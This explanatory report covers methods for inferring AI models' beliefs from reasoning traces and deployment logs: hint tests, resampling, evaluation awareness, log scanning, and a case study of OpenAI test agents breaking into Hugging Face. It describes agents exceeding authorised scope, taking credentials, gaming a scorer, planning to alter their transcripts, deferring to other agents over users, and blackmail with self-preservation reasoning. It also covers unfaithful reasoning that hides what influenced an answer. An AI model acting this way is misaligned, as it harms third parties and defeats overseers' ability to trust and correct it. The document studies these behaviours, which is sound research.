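A summary of a model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for the reasoning itself when an investigator wants to know what the model believed. For example, the summary "The agent checked the review and decided to install" omits that tests were skipped, which may be what the investigator needs to know. A summary can also remove the model's uncertainty by changing "probably fine" to "safe".

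The provider may still have the original reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that several developers shared raw reasoning from their internal models with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, under agreed terms. Even raw reasoning can be hard to read. In a report on one case of agent misbehaviour, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside the agents' own words. An investigator should treat such an interpretation as a hypothesis and check it against the original text.

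### Hint experiments

Even with the full reasoning, an investigator still needs to know how completely it records what influenced the model. In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39% (recounted in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*).

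Young then ran a similar test on 12 openly available models, which switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate varied with the hint and with the model, from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, but had little to do with the model's size.

| What the hint claimed | Share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
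|---|---|
| The model itself had chosen this answer before. | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer. | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer. | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer. | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission. | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to disclose that social pressure had influenced them. If the update agent's reasoning left out both a maintainer's opinion and a leaked test result, the omission would be weaker evidence of no effect for the opinion than for the test result.

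These percentages depend heavily on the counting method. The figures above come from one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 83% overall and raised Qwen3.5-27B's figure from 68% to 99%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, nearly twice Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

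Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for hint-related words. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A log that keeps only the answers therefore loses most of the admissions.

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared hints from these two sources in 15 openly available models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models about contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's views. The evidence appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, as either a plain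 summary or raw material such as emails. They then checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to those views, and did not count reasoning that merely mentioned them.

Every model stated this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool instead of a message, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1 32B. Every model also stated it less often when it had to infer the user's views from raw material. Some answers that didn't state the decision may have agreed with the user for other reasons, since the experiment did not establish what caused each one. Still, the evidence had the same wording in the message and the tool result, so its source seems to affect what models write down. The update agent gets nearly all its information about a release from tool results, so its reasoning may be least complete about its most important evidence.

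Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores misleading hints leaves no switches to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a different test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its verdict. Five other models then predicted its verdict on a similar patient, with and without the explanation. If $A$ is the share of correct predictions, the explanation's value is

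$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, it removes a fifth of the errors and scores 0.2. The models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. A model's own explanations helped more than those another model wrote for the same verdict, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own criteria.

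Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. GPT-5.2 justified its decision not to swerve a car by citing a principle against taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' sexes. An investigator can apply the same test to a log by checking whether the agent's stated reason predicts what fresh instances do in a slightly different case.

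Outsiders have less evidence for judging written reasoning from the newest closed models. Davies and Bearman found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### What an unmentioned hint shows

If a hint changed the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning is an incomplete account of what influenced the model. This omission doesn't establish that the model invented the rest of the reasoning or knowingly concealed the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, from tests on small models, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

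Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects a model's answer when the chain of thought doesn't mention it. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and chose 40 questions on which a hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it off after each sentence in turn, put each shortened version under the same question without the hint, and had the model complete it 100 times.

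As Macar and colleagues carried over more of the reasoning written with the hint into a prompt without it, the model reached the hinted answer more often. The rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence. If the reasoning had been an obvious pretext, the model would probably have rejected it once the hint was gone. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when a hint was present.

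*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Misleading evidence raised the probability of the wrong answer to 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning, whereas simply suggesting that answer did so about 70% of the way through. The researchers had no matching reasoning without a hint for comparison, so the later rise may partly reflect the model's usual tendency to settle on an answer near the end.

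A model nudged toward an answer may sincerely believe it. An investigator who reads its chain of thought can then identify the belief correctly but misunderstand why the model held it.

The investigator also has to decide how much to infer from silence. Suppose it is equally likely that the update agent did or did not rely on a warning in a tool result. Suppose too that, in tests, the same model mentions such a warning 40% of the time when it relies on it and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If the logged reasoning never mentions the warning, the probability that the agent relied on it falls only from 50% to

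$$\frac{0.5\times0.6}{0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.9}=0.4$$

If the reasoning does mention the warning, the probability rises to 80%.

### Resampling a transcript

Resampling shows whether a sentence in the reasoning affected what the model did next. Suppose the update agent wrote, "This release passed review, so it is safe", and then installed it. The investigator cuts the transcript just after this sentence and lets the model continue 100 times. For comparison, the investigator cuts it just before the sentence, has the model write something different there, and lets it continue another 100 times.

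If the agent installs the release in 80 of 100 runs with the sentence and 75 of 100 without it, the sentence explains little, even though it reads like the reason. The agent would usually have installed the release anyway. The difference could also be chance, since the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. With 1,000 runs on each side, the margin would be under 4 points, and the same percentages would be good evidence of a small effect.

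This result applies only to the sentence, and the belief may still have influenced the decision. The review result was already in the context, so the agent may have believed that the release was safe even without writing it down. To test whether the belief had an influence, the investigator should remove the review result as well. If only 20 of 100 runs then end in an installation, it probably did.

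Macar and colleagues applied resampling to a blackmail test like the one that Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5. They took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four open models, and continued each one 100 times from every sentence. Some sentences looked like a clear motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." To measure a sentence's effect, they compared the probabilities of the possible outcomes $a$ with and without it:

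$$D=\sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

This measure is zero if the sentence makes no difference. The update agent's change from 80% to 75% scores about 0.007. The sentences about survival scored only 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences that set out a plan scored higher. Macar and colleagues conclude that the sentences about survival were more a rationalisation than a cause, though they do not rule out that self-preservation influenced the models internally without showing in the text.

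A model often restates an idea after someone removes it, which can hide the idea's effect. Suppose the update agent runs 100 times without the sentence. In 60 runs it later writes that the release is safe, and it installs the release in 57 of them. In the other 40 it never writes this, and it installs the release in 18. The overall figure is still 75 out of 100, but the agent installs the release in only 45% of the runs where the idea stays out. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until an idea no longer came back. The sentences about survival disappeared after one to four attempts. Comparing these runs can mislead, because runs in which an idea never returns may differ in other ways. For example, the agent may have noticed a problem with the release and so never called it safe.

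The model should write the replacement sentence itself. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences written by people or taken from other transcripts, the outcomes changed little, apparently because the models often ignored text that didn't fit their reasoning. Replacements the models generated at that point had much larger effects.

Close reading of the text cannot replace these tests. In a geometry problem that Du and colleagues describe, a model twice wrote, in nearly the same words, that it might have made an error. The first sentence had no effect, but the second led the model to a point it had misplaced and raised the probability of its eventual answer from 52% to 94%. Language models that judged which steps mattered did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable.

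Resampling takes a lot of compute, and it requires the full reasoning and a model that can continue from the middle of it. An investigator with a long transcript will usually have to pick a few sentences to test.

### The belief that it is being tested

If the update agent thought its servers were simulated, its decision to install a release would not show that it considered the release safe. Evaluators face the same problem when a model behaves well in a safety test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, writing that one has recognised it, and acting on that recognition. A model can recognise a test without writing that it has or acting on it.

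Models differ widely in how often they write such remarks. Gema and colleagues found that 11 of their 15 models wrote them in fewer than 5% of responses in every condition, while Kimi K2.6 wrote them in 14% of its responses in one condition.

Developers discuss the problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model that identified three extreme scenarios as tests so often that Anthropic chose not to report the full results. Because the scenarios were so alike, Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised them as tests when it didn't write that it had. A later Anthropic card has a section on estimating this unwritten awareness.

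Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared six openly available models' activations with their written remarks about being tested. In every model, a probe on the activations could distinguish test prompts from real users' messages fairly well. But when the models responded to 1,000 prompts from the MASK benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The probe's score for a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would remark on being tested.

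This is good evidence that a model's silence doesn't show it believes a situation is real. It is weaker evidence that the written remarks are unrelated to the internal state. Every prompt in that comparison came from a test and very few responses contained a remark, so there was little variation to correlate. The probe may also have picked up the style of benchmark questions rather than a belief about them. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "test" side, the models wrote such remarks more often, so the remarks and the internal state are connected to some extent.

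Researchers could judge these probes better if they could directly observe when a model recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to print a section sign (§) when it recognises a test, and never to mention the test in words. The sign gives researchers a label to check a probe against, although the model may have learned only to print it after certain kinds of prompt, without recognising them as tests.

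Behaviour provides a further check. In the J-lens experiment, Sonnet 4.5 began to blackmail in a few runs after researchers removed its internal signs that the scenario was fictional. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that activations indicated awareness of a test in about 29% of audit scenarios. When Anthropic suppressed the related representations, the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. Believing it was being tested therefore seems to have affected some kinds of behaviour much more than others.

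If the update agent wrote "this may be a test", it may have been considering the possibility without accepting it. The investigator can use resampling to check whether the remark affected its decision. If the agent wrote no such remark, the investigator can look for details that might have suggested a test, such as a user called "Test User", and replace them with realistic ones in copies of the transcript. If the model installs the release much less often when run on these copies, the original agent probably installed it partly because it thought nothing real was at stake.

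## Analysing large collections of deployment logs

Companies that run language models store millions of transcripts. Most come from users who wanted help rather than to test the model, so they show how it behaves in far more situations than an experimenter could invent. But nobody chose the questions to be comparable, and there are too many answers for a team to read. Researchers therefore use language models to read the transcripts, then count the findings.

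### From conversations to counts

Researchers usually draw a sample of conversations, remove personal data, and have a language model extract some feature from each one. Software then groups similar features into clusters, and people check a small sample by hand. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to do this for Claude.ai, its chat service.

Clio has a model answer a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning, and groups answers with similar embeddings into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster and arranges the clusters into broader categories. Analysts see only the clusters that come from enough accounts and conversations and whose summaries pass a model's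 final check for private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects they knew. It recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. They estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. But a conversation's subject is much easier to identify than a belief, and the privacy rules, which remove small clusters, can hide rare beliefs. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on systems like Clio, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cluster too small to keep. If the update agent held a strange belief in only 30 conversations, an analyst might never see them.

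*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach to study the values that Claude expresses. The researchers drew 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from purely objective ("What's the capital of France?") to purely subjective ("Should I change careers?"). The researchers kept the two most subjective levels, which left 308,210 conversations. For each one, models identified the user's task, the values that Claude and the user expressed, and whether Claude supported, reframed or resisted the user's values.

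"Values in the Wild" found 3,307 distinct values that Claude expressed and grouped them as practical, epistemic, social, protective or personal. Practical values such as efficiency made up 31% of all mentions, and epistemic values such as logical consistency made up 22%. Claude supported the user's values in 43% of conversations and resisted them in 5%.

Raw counts would put "helpfulness" near the top for almost any task. To find the values that were typical of a particular task, Huang and colleagues compared the number of conversations containing both the value and the task, $O$, with the number they would expect if the two were unrelated, $E$:

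$$r=\frac{O-E}{\sqrt{E\,(1-p_{\text{value}})(1-p_{\text{task}})}}$$

Each $p$ is the overall share of the value or task. "Historical accuracy" scored 24.6 for discussions of controversial historical events, and any score above 4.33 counted as significant. For an association of a given strength, $r$ grows with sample size, so a high score is evidence that an association exists but not that it is strong.

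Six people checked the extracted features.

| Feature | What the model had to find | How often reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | Whether the conversation belonged in the sample | 97.8% of 90 conversations |
| Claude's values | Values that Claude stated or that its choices implied | 98.8% of 80 conversations |
| User's values | Only values that the user stated | 93.8% of 80 conversations |
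| Response type | How far Claude supported or resisted the user's values | 90.0% of 80 conversations |

For the values, the reviewers saw the model's answers and judged whether they covered what a person would have found. They would probably have agreed with the model less often if they had labelled the conversations without seeing its answers. Users had submitted these conversations as feedback, so they may not resemble the main sample. Huang and colleagues also did not measure how well the reviewers agreed with one another.

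The wording of the extraction prompt also affects how many conversations are counted as containing user values. The share was 45% when the prompt was limited to values that users stated, and 64% under the prompt for response type, which also allowed strongly implied values.

A harder problem is deciding whose values a response expresses. If a user asks Claude for a prayer, the reader may list "religious devotion" among Claude's values, although Claude was only writing what the user wanted. If the update agent drafts a vendor's advertisement, a reader might record "this software never fails" as one of the agent's beliefs.

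The method used to extract values, which are distinct from beliefs, can also extract factual claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) extracted 12,681 checkable claims, about two per chatbot message, from 1,500 conversations in a persuasion experiment. Only 52 conversations contained none. Because the chatbot was prompted to persuade people, the claims show what it said but are weak evidence of what it believed. The same problem arises in ordinary conversations whenever a user has asked the model to argue for something.

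### Agreement and deference

Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20% of the conversations where it supported the user's values, but in 1% of those where it strongly resisted them. Part of this difference comes from how Huang and colleagues defined the categories. They leave open whether Claude was responding suitably to the user or flattering them when it expressed the same value. Counting more conversations would not settle this, because users choose what to talk about.

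Suppose the update agent serves many companies and its operator has a million transcripts. In 50,000 of them, the user mentions a certain vendor, and 90% of these users think the vendor's releases are safe. The agent calls the releases safe in 41,000 of these conversations, or 82%. Two very different agents could have produced this total.

| | Agent whose answer doesn't depend on the user | Agent that usually follows the user |
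|---|---|---|
| User thinks the releases are safe (45,000 conversations) | Answers "safe" in 82% (36,900) | Answers "safe" in 90% (40,500) |
| User thinks they are unsafe (5,000 conversations) | Answers "safe" in 82% (4,100) | Answers "safe" in 10% (500) |
| Total | 41,000 | 41,000 |

Splitting the answers by the user's view shows which agent the operator has. If $a$ and $b$ are the shares of "safe" answers in the two groups, the overall share is only their weighted average, $0.9a+0.1b$, while the difference $a-b$ measures how much the answers vary with the user's view.

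Even this comparison can mislead, because users who distrust a vendor may have pasted in failed test results, and the agent would then answer differently because of that evidence. A better test is to have fresh instances answer a random sample of the conversations again, with the user's opinion left as it was, reversed, or removed. The difference between the answers to the original and reversed versions measures deference, and the version without the opinion shows what the agent tends to conclude from the evidence alone.

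Nobody mentioned the vendor in the other 950,000 transcripts. People may bring up a vendor mostly when something has gone wrong, and the agent might answer differently in these other conversations. The operator can check by adding the question to copies of a random sample of them.

The mix of users also differs between collections. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection, contained many requests to write prompts for image generators, while another, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contained more conversations that tested models' limits. Their own published results exclude Anthropic's business customers, for whom an agent like the update agent would normally run. They also discovered a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. Such a network would look like many independent users in a simple count of conversations.

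An investigator needs to plan these comparisons before aggregating the data. Because Clio's output contains only totals for clusters, Huang and colleagues could normally relate only two features at a time. To compare Claude's values, users' values and response type together, they had to sample another 1.5 million conversations and sort them by response type first.

### Searching agent transcripts

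A single agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts* by Transluce, a research lab that studies AI systems. It introduces a search tool called Docent, which lets an investigator combine exact database queries with steps in which a language model reads the results, as Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains. For the update agent, a query could select every transcript with an installation command, and a language model could then judge whether the agent had expressed doubt beforehand.

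The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs built a similar tool, Inspect Scout. Its searches, called scanners, use either fixed text patterns or a language model. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) show how they built a scanner to detect refusals after some agents did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks. They first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed those worded differently. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to a persistent one. In early runs the model sometimes continued the task in the transcript instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified its instructions.

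Beliefs are even harder to find with keywords, because an agent that assumes a backup exists may never write "backup". An investigator should tell the model reading the logs to separate claims the agent asserted from those it quoted, assumed for the sake of argument or wrote on a user's behalf, and should let it answer "unclear". Dubois and colleagues recommend making the model cite the relevant passages, because models used this way sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript.

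### How well model readers agree with people

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that pass rates alone cannot show how an agent got its results. Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, a test of airline customer service. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks faulty, for instance because the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. Excluding these tasks raised the average score of 13 agents, defined as the chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

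They also had two models look for faulty tasks, and later learned that a team at Amazon had done its own check. The table compares these three checks with their own judgements. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that were faulty, and recall is the share of faulty tasks that were flagged.

| Reader | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 82% |
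| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 72% |

Since exactly half the tasks were faulty, a reader that flagged tasks at random would agree 50% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{agreement}-0.5}{1-0.5}$$

This gives 0.64 for the Amazon team, 0.60 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.44 for GPT-5. Sonnet agreed with Kirgis and colleagues about as well as the other human team did, but it missed fewer faulty tasks and raised more false alarms. The comparison may slightly favour the models, because Kirgis and colleagues made their judgements after seeing a first set of automated results.

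Dubois and colleagues report a much better result for their refusal scanner, an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.998 on 400 transcripts. But a single researcher wrote the labels, and they name GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise. Judging whether an agent believed something is probably closer to judging whether a task is faulty, so an investigator should expect results more like those of Kirgis and colleagues.

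Models that read logs can also be biased towards long texts or the output of similar models, and they may miss details in the middle of a long transcript. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find "helpful" behaviour when it reads its own conversations. AI readers made errors in the 2026 Hugging Face investigation too.

Even an accurate label may not identify a belief. Kirgis and colleagues used a model-based scanner to find cases in which a customer talked an agent into breaking the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo broke policy this way about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their benchmark scores were roughly equal. The scanner would give the same label to an agent that came to believe the customer qualified for a refund and to one that knew the refund was forbidden but gave in.

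### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose the operator scans a million transcripts for cases in which the update agent believed a release was faulty and installed it anyway. The reader wrongly flags 1% of innocent transcripts. If nearly all the transcripts are innocent, that makes about 10,000 false alarms. If there are 100 real cases and the reader catches 90 of them, the share of flagged transcripts that are real is only

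$$\frac{90}{90+9{,}999}\approx0.9\%$$

Precision measured on a test set with many real cases is therefore a poor estimate of precision in deployment. In the airline test, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks. If its error rates stayed the same but only 1% of tasks were faulty, its precision would fall from 66% to about 2%.

A second reader can remove many false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first's. With the same error rates as the first, it would leave about 100 innocent transcripts and 81 real ones, few enough for people to read. But in the airline test, GPT-5 also wrongly flagged at least six of Sonnet's nine false alarms, when about four would be expected by chance. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to treat agreement between two models as independent confirmation.

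Kirgis and colleagues point out that which errors are tolerable depends on the purpose. If an investigator is looking for a rare event such as a deleted database, people can discard the false alarms, so missed cases matter more. One AI company has already missed relevant transcripts when scanning its own logs. Dubois and colleagues advise checking a sample of unflagged transcripts too, but this check is weak for very rare events. If the operator reads 1,000 unflagged transcripts and finds no real case, up to 0.3% of the unflagged transcripts could still be real cases (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or about 3,000 in this collection. Running a broader search first, such as one for every installation that followed a failed test, gives people a smaller set in which real cases are more common.

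If the aim is to estimate how common something is, both kinds of error matter, and the investigator can correct for them:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}-\text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false alarm rate}}$$

If the reader flags 3% of transcripts, catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the true rate is about 2.2%. If it wrongly flags 2% of the others, the true rate is about 1.1%. An estimate of how often a rare belief appears can therefore depend more on the reader's error rate than on the model under study.

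### From many instances to one

With these corrections, a large collection can show that a model tends to treat a passed review as proof of safety, and does so more often with some users or in some versions. It can also reveal habits that nobody thought to test for, but it cannot show what one instance believed at a given moment.

Even the overall rate has more than one explanation. If the update agent calls similar releases safe in 60% of transcripts, every instance may be about 60% confident that the release is safe, or 60% of instances may be almost certain that it is safe and the rest almost certain that it isn't. Smolin and Wilder found that instances diverge when they reason separately, so it is unsafe to assume that they all hold the average belief.

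The rate can still serve as a starting estimate for a single transcript if the transcripts behind it are similar enough to that one. Suppose the agent calls a release safe in 95% of the 10,000 transcripts where the release passed review. The transcript under investigation also contains a warning from a maintainer, and in the 200 transcripts with both a review and a warning, the agent calls the release safe only 30% of the time, so 30% is the better estimate. If the transcript also contains a second test report, perhaps only four of those 200 do too, and none contains the same report. The investigator then has no comparable transcripts left, and will learn more by questioning copies of the original instance.

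## The Hugging Face investigation of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then gave two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, access to the agents' transcripts. The investigators could not question copies of the main model involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and what they believed at the time.

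### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which means many agents had impossible tasks.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they all installed software through the same internal package store, and on July 8 some began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of their runs stopped at the same moment early on July 12,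 for reasons the investigators never learned, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the break-in public on July 16 and attributed it to "an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, according to its technical report.

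### The evidence

Wijk and colleagues had two main sources of evidence. The first was a copy of the message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to share, and the investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators also spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth.

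The board shows what the agents told each other, and the transcripts show what each agent had read and how it reasoned before writing a message. The transcripts also helped the investigators identify who was writing. Agents signed their messages with handles, and at first the investigators weren't sure that a handle always referred to the same agent. They also mistook "PHASEONE", which was part of an agent's name, for a stage of some project. On July 13 one agent admitted on the board that it had accidentally impersonated another. The investigators became more confident that a handle usually belonged to one agent only on their third visit, when they could trace nearly any message to the run that produced it.

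### A false belief about the scorer

Within an hour of the board's first message, an agent suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. Another agent later extracted its real flag and confirmed that the method worked. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, any agent could then have passed by submitting its calculated flag. Instead, agents spent days looking for ways to make it appear that they had captured the flag properly.

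Their messages and reasoning show that this was because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read each transcript and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by another route. The agent that founded the board told a newcomer with the same task that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL". Agents that had seen their calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", and some warned new arrivals not to look at theirs. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset wrote that they were interested in altering their own transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

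The agents may have hidden the flag's origin only as a precaution. If hiding it has little downside, an agent would do so even if it thought there was only a 20% chance that anyone would check. The agents were also clearly unsure how the scorer worked, since they ran experiments to find out.

The better evidence comes from agents that considered giving up their own chance of passing. Some of the experiments could ruin the run of any agent that tried them, and organisers mostly looked for volunteers with little budget left for their tasks. One poisoned agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If it had thought the scorer was as likely to check as not, it would have put its chance of passing with the calculated flag at about even, not near zero. Another volunteer, KAM1196A, received a message that seems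 to be a request to finish with a deliberately wrong answer instead of the calculated flag, on the grounds that it had no score to lose.

Even so, KAM1196A's reasoning reflects both what it believed and what it wanted. It noted that being poisoned lowered the value of its own run, and that the result would be valuable to many other agents. An agent that cared enough about the others might have volunteered even with a fair chance of passing. The investigators did not confirm that KAM1196A went through with the experiment, and they ran out of time to learn how the other agent's attempt ended.

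Wijk and colleagues state without hedging that the agents held this belief, and the evidence seems good enough to support that. They are slightly more careful in saying that the belief was false, which they call their "understanding". The transcripts alone could not have shown that OpenAI had no such check. It is harder to judge how many agents held the belief, because hundreds of them read the same board, so their repeated references to a strict scorer are not hundreds of independent readings of the ExploitGym paper.

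### Whether the agents knew the attack was out of scope

Before outsiders had seen any of the models' reasoning, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have thought they were cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The transcripts contradict the first suggestion. The agents' task instructions were to use only the specified weakness, and they included a warning that other approaches would fail. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued because "task impossible, peers doing it." A few agents acted on such doubts. One stayed out because it considered the attack malicious. Another kept using its stolen access but decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's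 machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, calling it social engineering.

Carreira's remark can still be true, because it concerns what the agents wanted. An agent may know it has no permission to enter a system and still not want to damage it.

Another possibility is that the agents thought other agents could give them permission. Agents on the board assigned tasks and issued "holds" and "vetoes", and one agent treated the absence of a hold as permission to try some stolen credentials. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. So an agent could believe that its user had not authorised the attack but that the board had. Of the few agents that thought about reporting a problem, some showed the same confusion by reporting to the board, which they treated as a reasonable authority.

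The agents might also have taken Hugging Face's servers for part of the exercise. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded this, and one described what it had found as a "massive real HF security breach artifact". But they looked for signs that agents knew the attack was unintended in only 10 to 30 transcripts, drawn from an early set of 285. If AI readers search $n$ random transcripts and find no exception, the largest share of exceptions still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

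$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This is about 10% for 30 transcripts and 26% for 10. If those shares applied to all 700 attackers, between 70 and 180 of them could have thought the attack was allowed. The calculation also assumes that the AI readers missed nothing.

The investigators claim "strong evidence" that agents often wrote that their behaviour was unintended, and this claim is well supported. They also write more broadly that "agents realized this activity was out of scope and unethical", but the sample is too small to establish this for every agent. A separate search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them went on to do so.

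### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Hugging Face's engineers concluded in their technical timeline that the agent wanted to "steal the test solutions" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). But Wijk and colleagues think the attackers mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

Part of their case is based on what the agents already knew. The agents could calculate their flags, and many were very confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would not have helped them much. Understanding the scorer better might have shown them how to pass.

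The investigators also had AI readers examine the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on July 11. The readers could attribute more than one motive to each agent.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, its code or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
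| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two motives are nearly tied here, but when a reader had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records of attempts for about 30%. A record of an earlier attempt could reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. They also had no time to inspect the labels carefully.

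JAN183411, the first agent to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers, fits neither label well. It hoped to find "prior agents' hidden logs" for its task. It reasoned that the logs might contain something new even if all the prior agents' attempts had failed, and that it had enough budget left to help others.

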